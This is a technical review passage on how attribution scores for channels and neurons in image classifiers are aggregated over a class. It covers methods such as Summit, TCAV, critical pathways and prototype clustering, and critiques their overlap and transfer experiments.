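Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, built an interactive tool that summarises how GoogLeNet represents each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using 1.2 million images. For every image and channel it records the highest activation anywhere in the channel's map:

$$Z_k(x)=\max_p a_{k,p}(x)$$

Hohman and colleagues preferred the maximum to the mean because they wanted to know how strongly a feature is present, and averaging over positions can dampen a strong response in one small part of the image.

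The researchers considered two ways of counting. The first is a top-$K$ count with a fixed $K$, which, as they point out, ignores how much the values differ. If one channel dominates an image, the rule still counts $K-1$ others, and if many channels are about equally active, it counts only $K$ of them. The second divides each $Z_k(x)$ by the sum over the layer's channels, then records channels from the largest share down for as long as their total does not exceed 3 per cent. If all 528 channels of a layer had equal maxima, this would record about 15 of them. If the top two had shares of 2.5 and 0.4 per cent, it would record only those two. The researchers chose the second rule for activations because a few channels usually had much higher maxima than the rest. A channel's class score is the number of the class's images for which it was recorded.

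This score measures a channel's activation, not its effect on the logit. $Z_k(x)$ does not depend on the class whose logit we want to explain. If channel C in the example is most active on images 1 and 3, Summit can count it as important on exactly the images where it lowers the logit by 8.

The researchers ran into a version of this problem when five channels in two early layers had high activations whatever the class. One of them responded to the frame of the image. Because these channels "were incorrectly indicating important features in many classes", the researchers excluded them by hand and recomputed everything. Channels that are equally active on every class are easy to spot, but the same check would miss a channel that is active on a single class and hardly affects that class's logit.

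Summit also links channels in neighbouring layers. For each pair, it records the maximum, over positions, of the earlier channel's contribution to the later channel's input. It then counts the class's images in which the earlier channel is among the five strongest influences on the later one. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, combines these links with the activation counts and selects the channels to display. Hohman and colleagues call the result an *attribution graph*, but its links measure influence on the next layer, not on the class's logit.

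The tool's best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. Its graph contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish detectors appear only in a middle layer. The researchers found that most of the tench photographs show a person holding the fish, and concluded that the network uses people detectors to represent the class. The counts show that these detectors are active on tench photographs, but not that they raise the tench logit, since they would be active on any picture of hands. Testing the conclusion would require attribution scores for that logit or an ablation. Hohman and colleagues suggest applying the same aggregation to relevance scores instead of activations.

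### TCAV and Visual-TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the share of positive images to explain whole classes. Its method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), scores concepts such as "striped" instead of single channels. The user supplies pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two sets using a layer's activations, and the direction $v$ perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept.

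On each image of the class, TCAV computes how fast the logit would rise if the activations moved in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla G\big(H(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means more stripes would raise the zebra logit, at least slightly, on 90 per cent of the zebra images. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless directions by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and keeping a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

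$S(x)$ uses the gradient without multiplying it by the activation, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. An image with no stripes can therefore still count towards the score. If every image has the same gradient at the last convolutional layer, $S(x)$ has the same sign for every image in the class, so the score for each direction must be 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks trained with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions written on them. Some of the captions were wrong in some training sets. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the object, and TCAV scores closely matched this. The researchers also tested how well people aggregate by eye. Fifty participants looked at sets of four images with heatmaps of important pixels and rated how much the model relied on the object and on the caption. They identified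 the more important one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, object that counting signs doesn't distinguish strong influences from weak ones. "Grass" and "dimples" could have the same score for "golf ball" even if one of them contributes much more. Their method instead averages attributions over images of the class, for example 200 of them. For each image, it computes integrated gradients for a layer's activations with a zero baseline, keeps the positive values and rescales them. It then weights each channel by how strongly the concept activates it and restricts the sum to the regions where the concept appears.

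They compared the two rules on five networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training images with a letter tag identifying the class varied by network, from none to all. They put wrong tags on 200 test images per class, and accuracy fell more for networks that relied more on tags. The average attributions of objects and tags largely followed the accuracy. TCAV scores followed it only for the network trained without tags, and were high for both objects and tags in the others.

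This is good evidence that the share of positive images loses information about size, though the experimental setup may exaggerate the loss. The networks ended in a pooling layer, and De Santis and colleagues computed their attributions at the last convolutional layer. If they computed TCAV there too, and a single linear layer followed the pooling, each direction could only score 0 or 1. At an earlier layer, scores between 0 and 1 would have been possible.

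### Normalising each image

The rules so far add up raw scores, so images with large scores count for more. In the example, the absolute scores on the four images sum to 21, 6, 12 and 6. Dividing each score by its image's sum gives every image equal weight:

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
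| C | −0.38 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

After normalising, B has a higher signed mean than A, although the raw scores haven't changed. This is an improvement if the scores on image 1 are large only because the dog fills the frame, since normalising removes that unwanted effect. But if channel A really did add 10 to the logit, normalising discards part of what the average contribution is supposed to measure. Top-$K$ counts and shares of positive images don't change, because rescaling an image's scores by a positive number preserves their order and signs.

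The choice of divisor also affects the class score. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of heatmaps, divides the absolute importance of a region by the absolute importance of the whole image. Dividing by the signed total instead would express each score as a fraction of the change in the logit, but a negative total reverses the sign of every score. The signed total on image 3 is −4, so C's score of −8 would become +2. When the total is close to zero, the fractions become huge.

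Visual-TCAV avoids negative totals by dropping negative values. It scales the rest so that they sum to the rise in the class's logit above the baseline, divided by the largest rise among all the classes. If the target class has the largest rise on an image, the sum is 1. Assuming this holds for every image in the example, and treating each channel as a single activation, the averages are 0.34 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for C. A channel that lowers the logit on average therefore gets a positive score. De Santis and colleagues dropped negative values because they were interested in evidence for the class, and the scores should be read only as measures of that evidence.

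### Choosing the images and the logit

Someone who wants to know how a network recognises Labradors might leave out the Labrador photographs that it misclassifies. Suppose the network misclassifies image 3, where the three scores sum to −4. Without that image, the signed means are 4, 3 and −1.33. C looks much less harmful, because image 3 was one of the two on which C's score was most negative. An average over correctly classified images describes how the network succeeds, but tends to miss the channels that make it fail. TCAV, Summit and the class masks of Fong and colleagues all select images by label, so they include misclassified ones.

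Some researchers select images by content. For concepts that appear only occasionally, De Santis and colleagues average over the images that contain them. They score "pews" for the class "church" on interiors only, so that the result does not depend on how often pews appear. This avoids the dilution that worried Lundstrom and colleagues, but it measures importance when the concept is present rather than across the whole class. If a channel adds 10 on a quarter of the images and nothing on the rest, its average contribution is 2.5 over all the images and 10 over those that activate it.

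For a misclassified image, one must also choose which logit to explain. Lundstrom and colleagues keep the two choices apart in their notation. They write $A_{ij}(x)$ for the attribution of neuron $i$ to output $j$ on image $x$, whose true label is $y$, and define

$$E_{ij}^{k}=\mathbb{E}\big[A_{ij}(x)\mid y=k\big]$$

This is the average contribution to the correct class when $j=k$. With $j\neq k$, it shows whether the neuron tends to raise the score of the wrong class $j$ on images of class $k$. For example, one neuron in their rover network raised "distant landscape" on images of distant landscapes, but it also tended to raise "distant landscape" and lower "sun" on images of the sun. Averaging only the contributions to the correct class would have missed the neuron's effect on the wrong class.

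Explaining the predicted class instead of the labelled class mixes scores for different outputs. If the network recognises 70 per cent of a class's images, the other 30 per cent contribute scores for the logits of other classes. Melander and colleagues use the highest logit on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This suits their study of what drives the network's outputs, but averaging the same scores over a class's images would describe that class only to the extent that the predictions are correct. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that work on text usually explained the top prediction, and compares this with explaining the loss on the correct label. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a study of heatmaps for image classifiers, reports results for the predicted and labelled classes separately.

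Using the loss as the target gives more weight to images the network is unsure about. Lundstrom and colleagues rank neurons by how much they reduce $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. A neuron that adds 0.2 percentage points to that probability reduces the loss by about 0.002 when the probability is 95 per cent, and by about 0.004 when it is 50 per cent. This makes the ranking closer to one based on accuracy loss, since a small change in probability is more likely to change the predicted class when the network is unsure.

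### Subtracting the other classes

All these averages can be high for channels that matter to every class. *CASE* (2025) counted how many channels were active for each class in several networks. In a late layer of a DenseNet the average was below 20, but in the corresponding layers of the other networks it was several hundred. The paper suggests that many of these channels carry shared features, which dilute the class-specific signal.

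One correction is to subtract the channel's average score on images of other classes. Suppose that on those images, A adds 2.5 to the Labrador logit on average and B adds 0.5. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.75 for A and 2.5 for B, so B now ranks above A. *VG-TIE* (2026), which turns rows of tabular data into images for a two-class classifier, similarly takes the difference between a feature's mean attributions in the two classes. It treats features with a difference near zero as less useful for telling the classes apart.

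With more classes, the result depends on which ones the comparison includes. *CHIP* (2019) found that the classes bullfrog and tree frog share important channels, whereas tree frog and zebra seldom do. Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and a fur channel contributes an average of 3 to each breed's own logit and 0 to every other class's. Subtracting the average over the 999 other classes lowers the channel's score for Labradors only from 3 to about 2.7, so the channel still looks important for Labradors in particular, although it does nothing to distinguish them from other dogs. Subtracting the average over just the other breeds would lower the score to zero.

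After subtraction, the score measures a channel's selectivity, and selective channels are not necessarily important. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing the most class-selective channels from a trained ResNet-50 reduced its overall accuracy less than removing random ones.

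## How far do the channels found on one image carry over to others with the same label?

The most direct test is to select the important units on each image separately and measure how much the selections overlap. Most such studies select a *pathway*, a sparse set of units across the layers that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. Some studies treat a whole channel as a unit, and others use a single neuron, meaning one channel at one position.

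An overlap figure means little without two comparisons. One is with chance. If each of two images selects a random fraction $p$ of a layer's $n$ channels, the sets share about $p^2n$ channels, and $2pn-p^2n$ channels are in at least one of them. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore about

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p^2n}{2pn-p^2n}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

This is 0.05 for sets that hold a tenth of the channels and 0.25 for sets that hold two fifths.

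Overlap between images of the same class should also be compared with overlap between images of different classes. Suppose attribution selects 20 of a layer's 100 channels for each image, and ten of those are edge detectors selected for every photograph in the dataset. If the remaining ten are random, two Labrador photographs have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.38, far above the chance level of 0.11. A Labrador and a bus overlap just as much, because the agreement above chance comes from the edge detectors and not from anything specific to Labradors.

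### Overlap within and between classes

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) report the figures needed for both comparisons in *NPC*, a paper on testing neural networks. They scored neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons so that each layer's scores add up to the logit. For each image, they selected neurons in every layer from the highest score down until the selected neurons accounted for a set fraction of the logit. They did this for 100 correctly classified images per class, computed the Jaccard overlap between the neurons selected for each pair of images in each layer, and averaged over layers.

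The table gives their results as percentages, at the settings they chose for their main experiments. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The chance levels come from the formula above.

| Network and images | Neurons selected | Chance overlap | Different classes | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 12.8 | 6.8 | 39.1 | 62.8 |
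| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9 | 11.7 | 23.2 | 48.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9 | 9.8 | 32.0 | 67.1 |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0 | 13.0 | 30.0 | 47.8 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1 | 25.9 | 32.2 | 54.9 |

In every network, the selected neurons overlap more between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The same-class overlap of 54.9 per cent on ImageNet means that two images with equally large sets share about 71 per cent of their selected neurons. The corresponding figures are 49 per cent for images of different classes and 41 per cent for random sets.

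The share of the agreement that is specific to the class varies by dataset. On the handwritten digits, more than half of the overlap above chance also exists between different digits. On ImageNet only about a fifth does, and the true share may be even lower because the chance levels in the table are probably too low. They are based on the average share of neurons selected, and chance overlap rises faster than that share. If 10 per cent of neurons were selected in half of the layers and 72 per cent in the other half, the average would still be 41 per cent, but chance overlap would rise from 26 per cent to 31, close to the 32 per cent that Xie and colleagues found between classes.

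(At the strictest setting, the paper gives a same-class overlap of 86.5 per cent for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The next two settings, which select more neurons, give 60.9 and 67.1. In the other networks same-class overlap only rises as the sets grow, so the 86.5 is probably a misprint.)

Xie and colleagues also counted how often each neuron was selected across all the images that the network assigned to a class. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, the neurons selected on more than 90 per cent of a class's images made up 17.7 per cent of a layer, or roughly two fifths of a typical image's selection. Their share of a typical selection was about four fifths for handwritten digits and one fifth for the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. One image's selection therefore mixes this stable core with neurons that are selected less consistently, and the two can't be told apart from that image alone. The core may also include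 neurons that matter to every class, but the paper doesn't compare the cores of different classes.

The average over a class can hide large differences between pairs of images. Xie and colleagues sorted each digit's images into four clusters by their selected neurons. These selections overlapped by 71 per cent for images in the same cluster, but by only 38 per cent for images of the same digit in different clusters. On ImageNet the figures were 55 and 33 per cent. Some gap is inevitable because the clustering algorithm groups similar selections, but images of the same digit in different clusters overlapped only about as much as images of different digits.

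### Routing paths and critical pathways

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, used a search instead of attribution scores. They attached a *gate* to each channel, a non-negative number $\lambda_k$ that multiplies the channel's activation map, and optimised the gates separately for each image:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,f(x;\lambda)\big)+\gamma\sum_k\lambda_k$$

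The first term penalises changes in the network's output $f(x)$, and the second pushes most gates to zero. The channels whose gates stay positive form the image's *critical data routing path*. For AlexNet, the method uses 1,152 gates, one for each channel in the five convolutional layers covered in the paper's *Supplementary Material*.

The researchers joined each image's gates into one long vector and clustered the vectors. They report that the paths showed consistent patterns within a class, and that human evaluators found them better than an earlier method at capturing similarity within a class. This is evidence of some agreement on whole channels, but clusters and human judgements don't measure what fraction of one image's path to expect on another image in the class.

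A search for a sufficient set can also select neurons that were inactive on the original image. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, call a neuron dead on an image if its activation is zero. Removing other neurons changes the inputs to later layers, which can activate a dead neuron, and the search may then keep it. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images in VGG-16, keeping the top 10 per cent of neurons. When the gates started at 1, about 8 per cent of the selected neurons had been dead on the original image. A greedy algorithm that they designed to exploit the problem raised this to about 69 per cent. Two images' paths may therefore overlap or differ because of neurons that were inactive when the network classified the images.

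Starting the gates at random values made the paths end up further from the neurons that were active on the image, and this extra distance is noise from the method's initialization.

Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contributions. They measure these with either the absolute value of activation times gradient, which they call a Taylor approximation, or integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Both methods give a dead neuron a score of zero. The two methods selected more similar pathways in later layers than in earlier ones, so in early layers the choice of method changes which neurons are selected even on a single image.

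### Pathways that favour class-relevant neurons

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, applied these methods to images of the same class and found that the pathways varied a great deal. They propose an alternative, GEN-CNP, in which a second neural network predicts which neurons to keep from the classifier's activations. They train it to preserve the classifier's prediction while keeping few neurons. The number of neurons kept can differ from image to image, whereas the other methods used the same sparsity for every image.

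The table shows their overlap scores for pathways within a class, in per cent.

| Method | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, ImageNet | VGG-11, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 |
| Gates, starting at 1 | 15.6 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 27.4 |
| Gates, random start | 9.0 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 7.3 |
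| GEN-CNP | 18.0 | 40.2 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On ImageNet, pathways from the two attribution methods score 15 to 19 per cent, and GEN-CNP's score 58 to 60 per cent. The 15 to 19 per cent can't be compared with the 55 per cent that Xie and colleagues found, because the numbers are on different scales. Lin and colleagues call their measure an average, but the printed formula adds up the Jaccard overlaps of all the pairs in each class and divides by $2n$, not by the number of pairs. The 0.0 in the bottom row also can't be a plain average for sets of any ordinary size, because two random pathways that each keep 5 per cent of the neurons, as in some of the paper's other experiments, would overlap by about 2.6 per cent. The scores can rank the methods, but they don't give the fraction of neurons that two images share. The paper also reports no scores for images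 of different classes.

Another difficulty is that Lin and colleagues select single neurons rather than whole channels. If one dog stands on the left of its photograph and another on the right, the same floppy-ear channel contributes different neurons to the two pathways. Agreement between images could be considerably higher if it were measured on whole channels.

The ImageNet scores also come from unusual networks. To save computation, Lin and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, trained the classifiers on the validation set, and measured the pathways on the same images. The classifiers labelled 99.9 per cent of those images correctly. Neural collapse may have made the pathways agree more on these training images than they would on new photographs.

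GEN-CNP's higher scores come partly from its design. Its training doesn't directly reward overlap, but a single network predicts the pathways for the whole dataset and uses class information from late layers to select neurons in early ones. It could therefore identify the class and output much the same mask every time. Its masks did preserve the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, at over 99 per cent. The low agreement between attribution pathways therefore doesn't rule out a common set of neurons sufficient for a class's images, because such a set can exist even if the highest-scoring neurons differ from image to image.

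### Testing a class's pathway on other images

Lin and colleagues then tested whether a pathway built from some of a class's images works on the rest. They drew a random subset of the images and kept the neurons that appeared in more than a set fraction of those images' pathways. Then they ran the classifier on images of that class with only those neurons active.

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, GEN-CNP's class pathways gave 100 per cent accuracy whether the subset held 60 or 10 per cent of the images. Integrated gradients gave at least 99.9 per cent, and activation times gradient at least 98.7 per cent. The complete AlexNet gets only 77.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pathways leave out noisy neurons that harm the full network's predictions.

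A simpler explanation is that the test uses the correct label to choose the pathway. It applies the cat pathway only to cats, so a pathway that made the network answer "cat" to every picture would score 100 per cent. To rule this out, one would have to apply the cat pathway to dogs and ships as well. The results for the two kinds of gates also suggest that the test measures something other than agreement. Gates with a random start had a lower overlap score than gates starting at 1 (9.0 against 15.6), but their class pathways were more accurate (100 per cent against about 82 per cent).

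Lin and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are "equally relevant for 1 or many samples", but their smallest subset was a tenth of a class, which is 100 images even in CIFAR-10's test set, so the experiment did not test pathways from one image. The transfer broke down on ImageNet, where accuracy was close to zero for every method once a neuron had to appear in more than 30 per cent of the pathways (AlexNet) or 40 per cent (VGG-11) to be selected.

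An earlier experiment includes the missing control and uses whole channels. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ranked VGG-16's channels for each CIFAR-10 class by their mean activation on the class times the size of the logit's gradient. They kept the top 10 per cent, or about 52 of 512 channels, in each of the last six convolutional layers and left the earlier layers intact. Without retraining, the reduced network accepted 98.6 per cent of images of the chosen class and 11.0 per cent of images of other classes.

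The reduced networks clearly didn't accept every image, so this is better evidence for a shared set of class-specific channels. But CIFAR-10 has nine other classes of equal size, so about half of the accepted images would belong to the wrong class. The paper doesn't report whether the test images were separate from those used to rank the channels. The result shows that a class's channels work for most of its individual images, but because the ranking came from class averages, it doesn't show whether one image would have been enough to identify them.

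Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, test the same thing by checking whether the connections a new image uses are among those used by training images of its class. They trace each image's *effective path* backwards from the output. For each neuron already on the path, they keep the fewest inputs that together supply a set fraction of its value, such as half. The class's path is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, nearly all the connections used by new images were on their class's path.

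The measure favours large unions, so this almost perfect score doesn't show that the images' paths agree. A class path that included every connection in the network would contain any image's path. Qiu and colleagues note that a class's path is so much larger than a single image's that the Jaccard overlap between them would be nearly zero. The images' paths must therefore differ a lot, because the union of identical paths would be no larger than any one of them.

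Containment was still partly class-specific. Qiu and colleagues also tested adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make the network choose a wrong class. Most had some connections outside the path of the class the network chose. The paths of different digits had an average pairwise Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. The overlap was 0.6 for 5 and 8, which have similar shapes, and averaged about 0.35 between 1 and the other digits.

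### Neuron paths in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar study on a newer kind of network, the vision transformer, in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which includes a feed-forward network. In the smaller models they studied, each of the 12 feed-forward networks has 3,072 neurons. The model applies each neuron to every patch, so a neuron's role is much like a channel's.

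Their *neuron path* has one neuron per layer. The algorithm picks the first-layer neuron with the highest joint score, then adds the second-layer neuron that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on through the layers. The joint score is a variant of integrated gradients for the correct class's probability, in which all the chosen neurons rise together from zero to their actual values. The printed formula multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, rather than multiplying each neuron's activation by its own gradient.

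The researchers found the paths of all 50 ImageNet validation images in each class and counted how often each neuron appeared. In most layers, a few neurons appeared much more often than the others. Chance can't explain this, since two random choices from 3,072 neurons would almost never coincide, but the recurring neurons could be ones that matter for every class. The researchers then compared classes by the cosine similarity of their neuron counts. For each of three randomly chosen classes, the classes with the most similar counts tended to be related in meaning, while those with the least similar counts tended to be unrelated. At least some of the recurring neurons must therefore depend on the class. The researchers show plots and example pictures but don't report how often two images of a class share a neuron.

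In a pruning test, Wang, Liu and colleagues used 40 images from each class to find the neurons that appeared most often among the top few in each layer. On ten other images from the class, they kept these neurons and set some or all of the remaining feed-forward neurons to zero. When they kept only five feed-forward neurons per layer, a 12-layer model classified 54.1 per cent of the new images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among 1,000 classes.

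This test uses held-out images, which is a strength, but it shares a flaw with the transfer test of Lin and colleagues. Both choose neurons using the correct label, so the mask itself may bias the network towards that label. Applying each class's mask to images of other classes would show how large this bias is. Keeping more than five neurons per layer lowered the accuracy. This is odd if the test measures how much of the network's normal processing survives, but would make sense if a smaller set biases the network more strongly.

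The pruning result also hardly depends on the attribution method. Selecting neurons by the joint score gave 54.1 per cent, and selecting those with the highest activations gave 53.2 per cent. The two methods differed more clearly on individual images. In ViT-B-16, removing each image's own neuron path lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while removing its most active neuron in each layer had almost no effect. These results don't conflict, because keeping neurons and removing them are different tests. But the pruning result is weak evidence that the joint score in particular carries over from some images to others.

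These transfer tests all built their sets of channels from more than one image. Wang, Liu and colleagues used 40 images per class, Lin and colleagues used at least 100, and Yu and colleagues used class averages. The best evidence for single images is still the pairwise overlaps reported by Xie and colleagues.

### Agreement by depth of layer

Early channels tend to respond to edges and colours, which occur in almost any photograph. Many of the same early channels may therefore score highly on two images of Labradors without being specific to that class. Later layers should have more channels that score highly on both Labrador images but not on images of buses.

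Wang, Su and colleagues found that gates in higher layers distinguished classes better. Yu and colleagues found that a channel's mean activation varied more from class to class in VGG-16's later layers, so they pruned only the last six layers. Both results concern differences between classes, and a channel that responds very differently to cats and ships can still vary a lot among cats.

Lin and colleagues measured the overlap within classes at each layer and found that, in AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the overlap of GEN-CNP's pathways increased with depth. The increase would probably be steeper if GEN-CNP did not pass class information back to the early layers. Xie and colleagues averaged their overlaps over all layers, so their figures don't show whether overlap changes with depth.

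Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, traced how the pixels of an image spread through the channels of VGG-16. They defined the main pathway as the channel in each layer that covers the largest part of the image. The main pathways of six CIFAR-10 images from one class coincided in shallow layers, such as layers 3 and 8 of 18, but those of ten images from ten different classes did not.

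Six images are too few to overturn the usual trend, and the measure differs because it records how much of the picture leads to a channel rather than how much the channel contributes to the logit. One of the early channels the six images shared corresponded to their backgrounds. Lyu and colleagues also compared 60 images, six from each class, and found a statistically significant difference between the classes when they combined all the layers. This supports class-specific pathways but does not show at what depth they arise.

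A pattern across layers found in one network may not hold in another, even one with the same architecture. Wang, Liu and colleagues selected the five neurons with the highest individual attribution on each image in two vision transformers, each with 12 layers of the same size. One was trained on labelled images from the start, and the other was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The distribution of selected neurons across the layers in one network was almost the reverse of that in the other.

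## Why do images with the same label rely on different channels?

Two photographs of hens can have very different channel scores because the network may have several *strategies* for the class, which are recurring patterns of channel use that each apply to some of the class's images. For example, it may use one pattern for white hens and another for brown hens. The scores may instead be noisy, and differ even though the network processes both photographs in much the same way.

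Either one lowers the overlap between images, so overlap figures can't tell them apart. But they make different predictions. If the network has strategies, the images' scores should form clusters, the same clusters should appear on new images, and the images in a cluster should have something visible in common. If the scores are noisy, averaging each image's score over slightly altered copies of the picture should bring the images closer together:

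$$\tilde s_k(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_k(x+\eta_i)$$

Each $\eta_i$ is a small random change to the pixels. If the noise is independent between copies, averaging over $n$ copies lowers a channel's variance across images from $\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to $\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$. With the earlier values of 5 for image-specific deviation and 1 for noise, 16 copies lower the variance only from 6 to 5.06. If the two values were swapped, it would fall to 1.31.

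*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) derives a smoothed gradient of this kind for features in a hidden layer. The paper uses it to compare how faithfully different scores describe the network, but does not use it to measure how much of the variation between images is noise. Most of the evidence on strategies comes from clusters.

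Both tests have limits. Smoothing doesn't correct errors that affect all the copies equally, such as a gradient that saturation has reduced to zero. A clustering algorithm will divide a class into as many groups as the user requests, even if the hens in that class vary continuously from white to brown.

### Are there real subgroups within a label?

Images with the same label may rely on different channels partly because most objects have several recognisable parts. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give the example of cars, which one can recognise by their wheels, headlights or windows. A photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels. To test whether channels are redundant in this way, they froze the early layers of a trained ResNet and trained new networks on some of the channels in an intermediate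 layer. In a wide network, accuracy on photographs from 100 classes was 81.2 per cent with all 160 channels and 80.1 per cent with an eighth of them.

Small subsets of channels therefore carry enough information to classify most images, but this doesn't show which channels the original network uses. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory predicts less variety within a network than the car example suggests. In the simplest case, where a class has two features and most images contain both, a network learns one feature, determined by its random starting weights, and memorises the training images that lack it. Different networks would then rely on different features, but each network would use the same feature for most images in the class.

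Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for subgroups within a single network. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until it classified all the training images correctly. The last-layer activations collapsed into five groups, but an algorithm that never saw the original labels could still split each group in two. A linear classifier trained on these ten clusters sorted test images into the original classes with 93 per cent accuracy, nearly as high as that of a network trained on the original labels.

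This shows that even small variation within a label can have structure. But airplanes and dogs differ far more than white and brown hens do, and a difference in activations doesn't necessarily affect the logit.

### Relevance scores for channels

Researchers who study strategies therefore often cluster attribution scores instead of activations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps of important pixels. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. One image classifier in this line of work recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls the number of clusters a critical decision and ranks classes by how cleanly their clusters separate.

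SpRAy can miss rare strategies. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) applied it to datasets with known subgroups, some very small. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the subgroups were severely unequal in size.

Heatmaps also don't show which channels the network used. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, obtain channel scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Xie and colleagues used to select neurons. Each neuron's share of the logit is its *relevance*. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ (its activation times the connecting weight) to the total input $z_j$ of neuron $j$, it receives the same proportion of that neuron's relevance $R_j$:

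$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

For example, if three neurons contribute 3, 2 and −1 to another neuron's input of 4, and that neuron has a relevance of 8, the three receive relevances of 6, 4 and −2. A channel's score is the sum of the relevance at all its positions. *Concept relevance propagation* (CRP) can then keep the relevance of one channel, set that of the others in its layer to zero, and continue back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows what this channel contributed and where.

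Achtibat and colleagues give an example of why activations can be misleading. Several channels in a VGG-16 respond to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. On a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. On a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

The researchers also found a class for which the network had more than one source of evidence. On a photograph of a safe with a watermark, some of the most relevant channels responded to the writing. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero, they found that the writing had helped the network but was not decisive. The network could also use other features of the safe.

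### Prototypical concept-based explanations

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, turn these scores into a description of a class's strategies. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), first computes a vector $\nu$ for each of the class's training images, with one relevance score per channel. It divides each image's scores by the sum of their absolute values. Then it fits a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes the vectors as coming from several overlapping clouds:

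$$p(\nu)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ is the share of images in cloud $i$, the centre $\mu_i$ is their average pattern of channel use, and the covariance $\Sigma_i$ describes how the channels vary together. PCX treats each cloud as a strategy and its centre as a *prototype*. It assigns a new image to the cloud under which the image's vector $\nu$ is most likely. The difference $\nu-\mu_i$ shows which channels the network used more or less than average for that cloud. On one flamingo photograph, for instance, a water channel contributed more than average and a channel for red contributed less.

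Many clusters matched visible differences between the images. An EfficientNet had separate prototypes for brown, white and black hens, and a VGG-16 had them for polar bears on ice, in water and against a grey background. In the "carton" class, one prototype covered cartons with cats inside, and cat channels raised the carton logit on those images. Other clusters came from labelling errors, such as photographs of tigers in the "tiger cat" class.

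The user chooses the number of prototypes, and the paper's examples range from one to eight. With a single prototype, the "fireboat" class seems to consist of boats spraying water. With more prototypes, boats that aren't spraying water get their own prototype. Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing the number automatically to future work.

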